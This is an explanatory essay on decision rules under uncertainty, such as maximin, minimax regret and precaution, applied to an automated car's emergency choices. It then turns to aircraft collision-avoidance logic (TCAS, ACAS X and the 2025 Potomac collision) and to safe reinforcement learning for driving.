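*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is the extra harm it does compared with the best option in the same situation. For example, if someone is on the pavement, the least harmful option is to swerve into the oncoming lane, which does 0.02 of harm. Swerving onto the pavement does 0.93, so its regret is 0.91.

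| Option | Worst harm | Regret: nobody else there | Regret: unseen cyclist | Regret: person on the pavement | Largest regret | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B: swerve into the oncoming lane | 0.62 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| C: swerve onto the pavement | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.075 |

Both rules select braking in lane, which has the highest expected harm of the three options. Its expected harm is 0.105 higher per emergency than that of swerving onto the pavement. Over 1,000 such emergencies, the total expected harm would be about 180 instead of 75.

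Maximin and minimax regret can also disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The lake's death is assigned a harm of 12, and the chemical's effect on animals that drink the water a harm of 5. The worst outcome is 17 if people add the chemical and 12 if they do nothing, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. But doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding the chemical, while adding it could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, so adding it is the minimax regret choice. Hansson thinks maximin is the truly precautionary rule, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo. A manufacturer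 that describes its software only as "precautionary" has therefore not explained what the software will do.

The best-known objection to maximin is that it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that he would have to fly to. The plane might crash, so maximin requires him to take the tedious job, however safe flying is and however good the other job is. Harsanyi adds that someone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street. In the street case, a car following maximin would still brake and hit the pedestrian even if the chance of anyone else being there were one in a million.

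Whoever lists the outcomes also has a lot of influence over what maximin selects. Suppose the designer adds a one-in-a-million chance that a lorry close behind will crush the car if it stays in lane, and rates that harm at 0.95. Swerving into the oncoming lane now has the least bad worst outcome, so the rule selects it instead.

Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when it gives roughly the same results as maximising expected value. This is convincing when the agent has probabilities, but less so for Harry, the physician who cannot estimate the chances that his patient will lose the use of a hand or a foot. Under maximin, Harry should leave the tremor untreated, which seems sensible, whereas Harsanyi's alternative requires him to supply his own probabilities.

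Harry could treat every possibility as equally likely, but Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this essentially arbitrary. In the street case, equal weighting would put the chance of someone being on the pavement at one in three. Braking would then have the lowest expected harm, at 0.18 compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the alternatives, but only because the designer had assumed a very crowded street without evidence.

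Designers usually know more than Harry does. Sunstein uses the term *bounded uncertainty* for cases where people know only the range in which a probability lies. If engineers find people on five of 100 similar pavements, the true rate is plausibly between 2 and 11 per cent. Swerving onto the pavement has less expected harm than braking unless the rate is above about 17 per cent, so it has less expected harm throughout that range. The designer can therefore compare the two without an exact probability or a worst-case rule.

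A decision rule can also give the worst case extra weight without ignoring the other outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends rules of this kind, basing them on aversion to risk rather than aversion to unknown probabilities. One simple way to do this in the street case is to score each option by a weighted average of its expected harm and its worst harm. Braking in lane gets the best score once the worst harm has about 14 per cent of the weight. Someone who wants the car to brake therefore doesn't need a rule as extreme as maximin, but does need to explain why a rare grave injury should count for more than its probability suggests.

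### When the worst case should decide

Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice but did not recommend it for every decision. *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (Gardiner, 2004) adapts Rawls's conditions into a "core" precautionary principle. It applies only when people lack reliable probabilities, care little for what they might gain by taking the risk, and face unacceptable outcomes if they take it. Gardiner later added that the threats must be realistic, which would exclude a far-fetched threat from a lorry.

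Sunstein reports an example of Gardiner's that shows the appeal of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. You can choose an option where you either receive $100 or get shot, or one where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

The street case fails the second condition. Braking in lane gives up a very good chance of sparing the pedestrian a 21 km/h collision, and that loss clearly matters. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't support braking in lane, even if the designer knows nothing about who is on the pavement.

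Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy. Many rules lead to the same choice as maximin when a precaution requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so such cases don't show what to do when the precaution requires a large one. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) similarly describes the rule as generally "a terrible idea" for regulation but attractive under some conditions, for instance when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

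Steel's objection is fair, but easy decisions still matter if people get them wrong. Driving a little slower past parked cars barely delays the driver and prevents some serious injuries, yet many drivers don't do it. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, suggests that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation captures people's intuitions better than any one principle. For cars, too, practices such as keeping a gap or slowing down where the view is poor may be more useful than a general theory of precaution.

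### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the more basic objection that strong versions of the principle give no guidance at all, because regulation, inaction and everything in between all carry some risk. These versions require action against a possible threat to health even without proof that it is likely. Sunstein argues that they seem to work only because people concentrate on one danger and overlook the others. The principle began in environmental policy and also has weak versions. Under the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

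The street case has the same structure. Swerving would protect the pedestrian but endanger the person on the pavement, so whether a designer wants the car to swerve depends on which of them the designer is thinking about. If the rule forbids any act that might seriously hurt someone, it forbids all three options.

Steel calls this the dilemma objection: weak versions are trivial, and strong ones contradict themselves. Some defenders reply that the principle should apply only to threats with enough evidence behind them. Steel points out that this doesn't help when there is just as much evidence that the precaution itself is harmful. His own answer is that a precaution must be proportional, which he defines by two requirements:

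- *Consistency*: the version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it.
- *Efficiency*: among the precautions that pass the first test, people should prefer the less costly.

These requirements work better for choosing a speed than for deciding what to do once the pedestrian is in the road. They don't settle that decision, since a version strict enough to forbid the swerves may also forbid hitting the pedestrian. For speed, one possible rule is "slow down wherever someone could plausibly step out within the car's stopping distance, if not slowing might seriously injure them". On a city street, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h is unlikely to injure anyone seriously, so the rule is consistent. On a motorway, suddenly dropping to 40 might well cause a crash, so the same concern about serious injury would count against it. Efficiency then favours slowing down beside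 parked cars over slowing down everywhere.

A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes him for leaving terms such as "catastrophe" largely undefined. The same criticism applies to words like "plausibly" and "seriously" in the speed rule. Engineers would have to replace them with numbers, though they could often choose rough ones.

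### Slowing down before the emergency

The street case depends heavily on the car's speed. The table uses the same response time and braking as before.

| Speed (km/h) | Stopping distance (m) | Result with a pedestrian 14 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.8 | Stops about 7 m short |
| 40 | 11.0 | Stops about 3 m short |
| 45 | 13.5 | Stops about half a metre short |
| 50 | 16.2 | Hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h |
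| 60 | 22.4 | Hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h |

At 40 km/h the car stops in about 11 metres, so the dilemma never arises and nobody has to estimate who is on the pavement or decide how much a bystander's safety should count. People who want to minimise expected harm and people who believe in strict prohibitions can both accept this policy, because it prevents the injury without putting anyone else in serious danger.

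The margin depends on how quickly the driver reacts. A human driver who is travelling at 40 km/h and takes 1.2 seconds to react would still hit the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. To stop in time, that driver would have to be travelling at about 29 km/h or less.

The law has long had a rule of this kind, *assured clear distance ahead*, which requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. It comes from common law, which judges develop through their decisions, and several American states, including Ohio, Michigan and Pennsylvania, have also written it into statute. The rule is precautionary because a driver approaching a blind bend doesn't have to estimate the chance of an obstruction beyond it. Parked cars can shorten the clear distance, since someone may come out from between them. Courts differ over exceptions for sudden emergencies.

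Many drivers break the rule at night. A lorry's dipped headlights light up about 76 metres of road, which is enough to stop from roughly 84 km/h on dry pavement, and people often drive faster than that.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving similarly requires designers, in its Rule 5, to build automated cars so that critical situations, including dilemmas, do not arise. It suggests better sensors and brakes, warning signals for people at risk, "intelligent" roads, and limiting the cars to traffic they can handle. The cars should also drive defensively and anticipate danger. But the Commission accepts that some risk is technically unavoidable, and would allow automated driving as long as it does less harm overall than human driving.

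No safety margin can cover every case without making the car useless. To stop for somebody who steps out two metres ahead, the car could go no faster than about 13 km/h. A kilometre takes 72 seconds at 50 km/h, 90 seconds at 40, and more than four and a half minutes at 13. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h adds 18 seconds per kilometre and protects everyone who steps out more than about 11 metres ahead, while slowing further to 13 adds about three more minutes to protect those who step out closer.

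Whether even an 18-second delay is worthwhile depends on how often these emergencies happen. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one in every million kilometres of driving past parked cars. With one person in each car, slowing to 40 km/h would then add 5,000 hours of delay for each emergency it prevented. If the car would otherwise have swerved onto the pavement, preventing the emergency avoids an expected harm of 0.075. Avoiding a total harm of 1 would therefore take about 67,000 hours of delay, or 7.6 years.

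If a harm of 1 means a death that takes 40 years of life from someone, the delay is justified even if time spent in traffic is completely wasted, unless the emergencies are more than about five times rarer. This calculation needs a probability, so precaution still depends partly on expected harm. But a rough figure is often enough, because the answer stays the same over a wide range of probabilities. Engineers can also reduce the delay by slowing the car only where an obstruction blocks its view. On a ten-kilometre journey with one kilometre of parked cars, the passengers would arrive 18 seconds later.

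### Stopping for dangers that aren't there

A cautious machine may stop too often, which is a literal case of the paralysis that Sunstein describes. In 2010 the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*. A robot crossing a busy room predicts where each person might go and looks for a path that avoids all those places. The further ahead it predicts, the more places each person could have reached. Somebody who walks at 1.4 metres per second could be anywhere within 4.2 metres after three seconds, which is enough to block a corridor eight metres wide. With a few people about, the robot finds no safe path and stops, although a person could have walked through.

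More precise predictions of each person's path don't fully solve the problem, because a dense enough crowd leaves no gap. People get through crowds by making room for one another, so Trautman and Krause proposed that the robot should predict how others will respond to its movements. Car designers likewise have to assume some cooperation, for example that most people waiting at the kerb will stay there while the car passes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also makes such assumptions. When an assumption about a pedestrian is wrong, the pedestrian is likely to be the one harmed. Designers should therefore rely on cooperation less near a school than on an ordinary street.

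False emergency braking happens when a car detects a danger that doesn't exist, or misjudges a harmless object, and brakes hard. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. It knew of no resulting crashes or injuries at the time. The complaints don't give a reliable rate, because many drivers never report a false alarm and some who complained may have been mistaken about the cause. But they show that false alarms happen to ordinary drivers, and a car that brakes hard without need can surprise the driver behind.

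If the system braked less readily, it would give fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. The alarm threshold formula expresses this trade-off, and American regulation addresses both sides of it. In April 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks by September 2029 for most manufacturers. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year. The main US carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025.

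The standard also includes two tests for false alarms. In one the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system may not brake at more than about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity in either test. These tests are sensible, but a car could pass both and still brake for a shadow or an overhead sign.

### Where a car can safely stop

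When an automated system cannot continue normally, it needs a *safe state* to fall back to. The Commission says that in an emergency the car must enter a "safe condition" without human help, and that its software should make a sudden handover to the driver virtually unnecessary. In 2017 it also called for countries to harmonise their definitions of a safe condition. Defining it simply as having stopped would not always work, because a stopped car can be dangerous if other vehicles are approaching at speed.

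*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two such cases from October 2025, in which both Tesla drivers died. On 6 October, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9.25 pm. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. On 31 October, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am, and a pickup truck hit it from behind.

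The news site Electrek matched the two crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, the Florida report lists the car's speed as zero and its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". In both the Florida and Arizona reports, Tesla redacted the account of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, calling them confidential business information. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped.

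Electrek suggests that the Florida car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, but it also mentions a medical emergency. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* adds that the drivers may have fallen asleep, causing the system to stop the cars. If the cars braked for nothing, the engineers need to improve detection or raise the alarm threshold. If they stopped because the drivers were unresponsive, the system may have worked as its designers intended, and the fault would lie in treating a live lane as a safe place to stop. The public reports don't establish which happened, so the crashes are not yet evidence that either policy failed, though they do show that stopping on a fast road can be fatal.

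The drivers behind may not be able to stop in time, even though the rule of assured clear distance applies to them too. At 65 mph, a lorry driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 128 metres to stop, and dipped headlights light up much less than that. The stopped car's rear lights are visible from further away, but the lorry driver may take some time to realise that the car isn't moving.

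The danger also grows with every vehicle that passes. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and one driver in 10,000 fails to avoid a stopped car. Ten minutes there would then carry a collision risk of about 1.7 per cent. A car that can still steer and detect the road should therefore normally try to reach the hard shoulder or the next exit. If it can no longer detect the road, stopping in lane with its hazard lights on may be the best it can do.

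A designer therefore has to rank several fallback states and specify when each is available, rather than programming the car to stop whenever the situation is uncertain. A precaution can be deadly in the wrong place, so aircraft collision-avoidance systems suppress instructions to descend when the aircraft is near the ground.

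## Working out the choice in advance: aircraft collision avoidance

Whichever policy a car follows, working out a better choice takes time, and in an emergency the delay can do more harm than the better choice prevents. Aircraft engineers reduce this delay by doing nearly all the calculation beforehand. Their experience also shows what happens when a choice made years earlier is applied to a situation the engineers did not expect.

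### When further thinking is worth the delay

The statistician I. J. Good argued that a rational agent should take into account the time and effort that thinking requires when making a decision. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a rule that a program should keep computing only while the expected improvement in its choice is greater than the loss from the delay.

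In the street case, swerving onto the pavement (option C) has the lowest expected harm, at 0.075. Suppose another 100 milliseconds of looking would reveal exactly who is there. The car would then swerve into the oncoming lane, or onto the pavement if there was a cyclist in that lane. Its expected harm would be 0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.0215. Looking would therefore reduce expected harm by about 0.054 if it took no time.

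But a swerve that starts 100 milliseconds late may no longer clear the pedestrian. If the car also waits before braking, it hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h instead of 21. Assuming harm rises with the square of impact speed, this raises the harm of the collision from 0.18 to about 0.29. Looking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the delay makes the swerve fail is below about 20 per cent. If the car brakes while it looks, the limit rises to about a third, because a failed swerve does less harm.

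Some calculations are not worth any delay. Option C is the best choice as long as the chance that someone is on the pavement is below about 9 per cent, so working out whether it is 5 or 6 per cent would not change the decision.

The rule is awkward because estimating the value of a calculation requires another calculation. Russell and Wefald suggested using quick, rough estimates that look only one step ahead. A designer can often avoid the problem altogether by doing the calculations before the emergency, when an hour's delay harms nobody.

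### TCAS: rules written by hand

TCAS, the collision-warning equipment on large airliners, was developed in response to a series of midair collisions. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe one over the Grand Canyon in 1956 that killed 128 people, one over San Diego in 1978 that killed 144, and one over Cerritos, California, in 1986 that killed 82. After Cerritos, Congress made the equipment compulsory in the United States.

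The current version, TCAS II, gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, Traffic") tells the pilots to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory, or avoidance command, tells them to do something about it, such as climb. The system chooses a command in four steps:

1. It estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest and how far apart they will then be, assuming that both continue in a straight line. If both figures are small, a command is necessary.
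2. It works out where a standard climb and a standard descent would take the aircraft, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds.
3. It picks whichever direction gives more separation.
4. It picks the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough separation.

TCAS estimates the time left by dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds left. TCAS also calculates a shorter time because the other aircraft might turn or speed up towards the one carrying the system.

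When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange messages so that the crews do not both climb into each other's path. If both systems choose the same direction at once, the one on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice.

These steps are easy to follow, but the full logic is not. Over the years, engineers added many special rules and settings to deal with sensor errors and differences in how pilots respond. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that nobody could still explain why some of the rules were there, and that correcting one part had caused unexpected changes in others. Written rules can be easier to scrutinise than a calculation, but much of that advantage disappears when there are too many of them and people have forgotten the reasons for them.

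### Überlingen

In July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had followed TCAS, and the other had followed a controller who did not know what instructions TCAS had issued.

TCAS based its choice on a single prediction of what each pilot would do, and its logic did not allow the reversal that was needed. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that engineers later changed the logic to handle this particular situation, but that making it robust in general required a different kind of design.

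A better rule about obeying TCAS would also have helped, since one crew had to choose which of two instructions to follow. But recorded radar data show that pilots respond differently, so a system that is safe only when everyone follows the rule has too little safety margin. Car designers face the same problem, because a pedestrian may freeze, run or jump back.

### How ACAS X chooses

ACAS X, the intended replacement for TCAS, minimises expected cost. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed the approach for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. It has five parts:

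1. *A model.* Engineers assign probabilities to where the aircraft may go next and how the pilots may respond. Each combination of positions and speeds is called a state, and the model may need as many as 10 million of them.
2. *Costs.* A near-collision has a very large cost and a command to the pilots has a small one. Reversing a command or demanding a steeper climb or descent costs extra.
3. *A backward calculation.* A computer starts from the moment of the possible collision, where it knows the costs, and works back one step at a time to find the cheapest action in every state. The method is called *dynamic programming*.
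4. *A table.* The computer stores the results. In 2012 the whole calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, and the table filled about 300 megabytes.
5. *A lookup.* Once per second, the equipment on the aircraft estimates from its sensors how likely each state is, and uses those probabilities to find the right advice in the table.

This is the calculation used to minimise expected harm, repeated for each moment before the collision. There are more possible sequences of events than particles in the universe, but the computer doesn't have to list them because it works backwards. To find the best action at any moment, it needs only the expected harm it has already worked out for the next moment.

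### A small backward calculation

In an invented example, two aircraft are about to pass each other, with time for two decisions first. They collide if they are at the same altitude when they pass. A collision carries a penalty of 100, and each command carries a penalty of 5.

At each step without a command, our aircraft has a 50 per cent chance of staying at its level, a 25 per cent chance of drifting up one level and a 25 per cent chance of drifting down one. After a command to climb or descend, it has a 90 per cent chance of moving one level in that direction and a 10 per cent chance of staying where it is. The other aircraft flies level throughout.

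The calculation starts with the last decision. If the aircraft are at the same level, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 100 = 50 with no command and 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 with a command. The command's penalty is lower, so being at the same level with one decision left has an expected penalty of 15. If the aircraft is one level above the other, the expected penalty is 25 with no command and 5 with a climb, which rules out a collision. If it is two levels above, it cannot drift far enough to collide, so the expected penalty with no command is 0.

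The first decision uses these results. At the same level, giving no command has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 15 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 10. Commanding a climb has an expected penalty of 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 11.

| Position of our aircraft | Last decision: no command | Last decision: best command | First decision: no command | First decision: best command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 50 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
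| One level above | 25 | 5 | 6.25 | 5.5 |
| Two levels above | 0 | 5 | 1.25 | 5 |

If the pilot's aircraft is two levels above the other, the system should stay silent. If it is one level above, the system should tell the pilot to climb at once. If both are at the same level, where the danger is greatest, the system should wait. An immediate command would usually have to be followed by a second. After waiting, there is still time for a single command, and the aircraft may have drifted apart enough to make one direction clearly better.

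Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same delay in a simplified version of ACAS X. It surprised people who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no such delay. The new system's waiting followed from the probabilities and penalties, without anyone writing a rule that told it to wait.

The choice also depends on the penalties assigned to each outcome. If the penalty for a command were 3 instead of 5, the system in the example should give one immediately, because waiting would carry a penalty of 8 and a climb 7. The penalty for a command therefore reflects a judgement about how many unnecessary commands are as bad as a collision. Unnecessary commands add to the work of pilots and controllers, and a sharp climb away from one aircraft may lead towards another. The mathematics cannot determine how to weigh these harms against a collision. The ACAS X team arrived at its weighting partly by trial,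 running the logic on test encounters, asking experts what they disliked about the results, and adjusting it over six rounds.

### The last five seconds

Oddly, the simplified model also gives no command when a collision is less than five seconds away. This follows from its assumption that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, not from a decision to give up on the people on board. Under that assumption, a later command cannot change the outcome but still carries a penalty, so the model gives none.

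Real pilots sometimes respond sooner. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a collision, and that a pilot who responds in time will certainly prevent it. With the numbers from the example above, a command is worth giving if the chance of a timely response is more than 10 per cent, because 0.1 × 50 = 5. With a realistic penalty for a collision, a far smaller chance would be enough. When the researchers allowed for immediate responses, the model gave commands later, as expected. The version used to produce the actual ACAS X table includes a wide range of response times.

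A policy that is optimal for its model can therefore still be wrong in practice. The five-second silence was easy to spot because the researchers plotted the policy as a simple diagram. A similar mistake in a rarer situation, among 10 million states, would be much harder to notice.

### What the new logic gained

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested ACAS X on radar recordings of more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had given alerts, and on simulated encounters. Of every 1,000 encounters that would have ended in a near-collision without any equipment, about 90 still did with TCAS and about 48 with ACAS X. The paper puts the reduction in collision risk at 47 per cent. (It also prints a figure of 54 per cent, which seems to be the share of the risk that remained.)

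ACAS X also gave 40 per cent fewer alerts. This matters because, in some situations, more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Alerts fell by 56 per cent for aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically, and by 78 per cent for those 1,000 feet apart.

ACAS X gave fewer alerts and also missed fewer collisions because it distinguished dangerous encounters from safe ones more accurately. The trade-off suggested by the alarm threshold formula, in which fewer alerts mean more missed collisions, applies when a system's information and its way of using that information are fixed.

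It did worse when aircraft approached parallel runways side by side, giving over a third more alerts than TCAS. The engineers had not included these approaches in the model, so the system did not account for aircraft that were meant to be close together. Optimisation could still leave situations out, as earlier rules had, but engineers could now correct the model instead of adding another exception to the logic.

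Later FAA studies of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, found a different balance, with a 20 per cent improvement in safety and 65 per cent fewer alerts, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). These studies used different encounters from the earlier ones, so the figures do not show that the system got worse, but they are probably a better guide to what airlines can expect.

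No airline has benefited from ACAS Xa yet. Engineers completed its technical standard in 2018, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment that they could not certify in Europe. Nothing requires American airlines to switch from TCAS.

### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines for American Airlines was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

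The jet had TCAS, and its crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. The advisory consisted of the words "Traffic, Traffic", so the crew would have had to study a display to locate the helicopter. They were turning towards a short runway at night in gusting wind, and the NTSB thinks they probably did not make a focused search. The airline had also trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone button at the same moment and its crew did not hear the instruction.

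TCAS gave no avoidance command, even though the aircraft kept converging. The system suppresses all such commands below 900 feet (about 270 metres) when an aircraft is descending. The NTSB concluded that the equipment had worked as designed and that it had failed to prevent the accident because of that design.

The altitude limit originally made sense. TCAS suppresses commands to descend near the ground because they are dangerous there, and it also suppresses commands to climb, to avoid false alarms. Early versions could not tell whether another aircraft was flying or on the ground, so planes waiting to take off triggered commands to crews who were about to land. Modern transponders, the radio devices that answer TCAS, can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit when they came into use. Similarly, manufacturers designed American airbags around unbelted adults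 long after most people had started wearing seat belts.

Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment and measured the risk of a near-collision, which it defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Equipment | Result compared with the TCAS on the jet |
|---|---|
| TCAS, with commands allowed down to 300 feet | Risk more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa, with the present altitude limits | No command, but a traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier |
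| ACAS Xa, with commands allowed down to 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, fitted to the Black Hawk | Risk more than 50% lower |

The better logic that came from decades of optimisation would not by itself have produced a command on the jet, because ACAS Xa switches commands off below the same altitude limits as TCAS. Lowering those limits would have reduced the risk even with TCAS's older logic.

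The simulations assumed that pilots would obey every command within five seconds. The same kind of assumption failed at Überlingen, but it is more reasonable here because PSA trained its crews to follow a TCAS command even against a controller's instructions. The effect of a lower limit on all the other landings is less certain. Before the accident, planes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. If many of these encounters produced a command, crews would often have to abandon a landing close to the ground, which has its own dangers, and they might start to distrust the system.

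Controllers already have this problem with the separate collision alarm on their radar screens. The NTSB cites estimates that 81 to 87 per cent of the alarm's alerts are false or unnecessary. In the half hour before the accident, the alarm was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions, and the alert that warned of the accident sounded the same as the others.

### What the NTSB recommended and what has followed

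The NTSB made 50 recommendations in January 2026. Several concern the equipment on aircraft:

- The FAA should require ACAS X on new aircraft that now have to carry TCAS, and have existing ones refitted.
- It should study whether ACAS Xa could safely give commands at lower altitudes and, if so, require the change.
- Traffic advisories should include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height.
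- Standards bodies should finish the helicopter version, and the FAA should then require it in the busiest airspace.

Asking for a study before lowering the altitude limit is reasonable, because little is known about the false alarms that would result. But nobody had to produce a similar study to keep the old limit after the reason for it had gone. A fixed rule can stay in place for decades simply because evidence is required only to change it.

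The NTSB also wants aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. In its simulation, such a system would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. Each alert would have indicated where to look, and the first might have given the crew time to think.

The FAA's fastest response was to keep helicopters and jets apart. The helicopter route along the river had allowed as little as 75 feet of vertical separation from jets landing on that runway, and in March 2025 the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts. Like slowing down beside parked cars, separating the aircraft makes the emergency less likely without requiring anyone to compare harms.

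Legislation has taken longer. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025, and the House passed a competing one in April 2026. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reported that in November 2026 they agreed on rules for civilian aircraft but not for military ones. On 7 December they announced a full agreement. According to Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, the agreement would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that already have to broadcast their positions, and would direct the FAA to plan how to advance ACAS X. Both chambers still have to pass the final bill, and the president has to sign it.

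The agreement would also stop the armed forces from switching off their broadcasts on routine flights, a practice that the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) calls a loophole. The Black Hawk was not broadcasting, but the NTSB found that this did not contribute to the accident, because the jet had no equipment to receive the signal. The requirements to broadcast and to carry receivers are each much more useful with the other in place.

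A plan to advance ACAS X falls short of the requirement the NTSB asked for. Installing the new system would also not be enough without lower altitude limits. Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, reports that 47 of the 50 recommendations remain open.

### Policies that a computer learns

A table like the one in ACAS X would be far too large for a car on a busy street, because each additional quantity multiplies the table's size. A driving program might track eight other vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists, with four numbers for the position and speed of each, or 48 numbers in total. If each number could take only ten values, the table would need 10⁴⁸ entries.

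*Reinforcement learning* avoids having to work out the best action in every state. A program practises in simulation and gradually adjusts a neural network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Most of the computation still happens in advance, because in an emergency the car only has to run the trained network. In *safe* reinforcement learning, the program also has to keep a separate measure of danger below a set limit.

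Li and Okhrin (2025) used this method in *Learning to Drive Ethically* to train a car on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded in American cities. The network selects a target speed and a position in the road, and ordinary control software steers the car there. The reward covers progress, speed, comfort and avoiding crashes. The danger measure combines the average expected harm to road users, the differences in expected harm between them, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

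Dangerous moments were so rare in the recordings that the program learned little from them at first. Li and Okhrin therefore made it train more often on the experiences it had predicted badly, including the few with high risk.

They then tested the car on 75 scenes it had not seen before. The "ethical" version counted everybody's risk, and the "selfish" version counted only the car's own. The standard version had no danger measure, though it still lost reward for crashing. The table gives the average risk scores under the strictest limit on danger.

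| Version | Risk to other road users | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The ethical version put 82 per cent less risk on others than the standard one. In one scene, the car was behind a cyclist and facing heavy oncoming traffic. The standard version tried to squeeze past, and the ethical version stayed behind.

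Counting other people's risk also seemed to make the car itself safer, but this result is less certain. With the loosest limit, the selfish version had a lower risk to itself (0.025 against 0.031). In the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, considering other people slightly increased the car's own risk. Both effects are plausible, since driving gently reduces conflicts but sparing someone else sometimes means accepting a little risk.

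The study shows that a program can learn a moral aim well enough to change how it drives, but it is much weaker evidence about emergencies. The scenes were mostly everyday traffic, and the car always received accurate information about nearby road users, so it never had to guess whether a parked van was hiding someone. The limit on danger also applied to the average over many runs, so a policy could meet it by being very safe nearly all the time, even if it was occasionally very dangerous.

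### When nobody can read the rule

In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that engineers might be unable to understand automatically generated logic by reading it. Regulators would then have to trust the method that produced it as well as test the result. For ACAS X, this is a reasonable substitute for understanding the logic directly. An investigator can look up the table's recommendation for a particular state, trace it back to the probabilities and costs, and check whether those were right. If the costs are wrong, engineers can change them and recalculate the whole table in minutes.

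An investigator can learn less from a trained network. It has no separate entry for each situation, and nobody has calculated that its action is the best available. The danger measure is still public and open to argument, but the network may not have learned to follow it. A person hurt by the car could find out what its designers wanted it to do, but not why it did something else.

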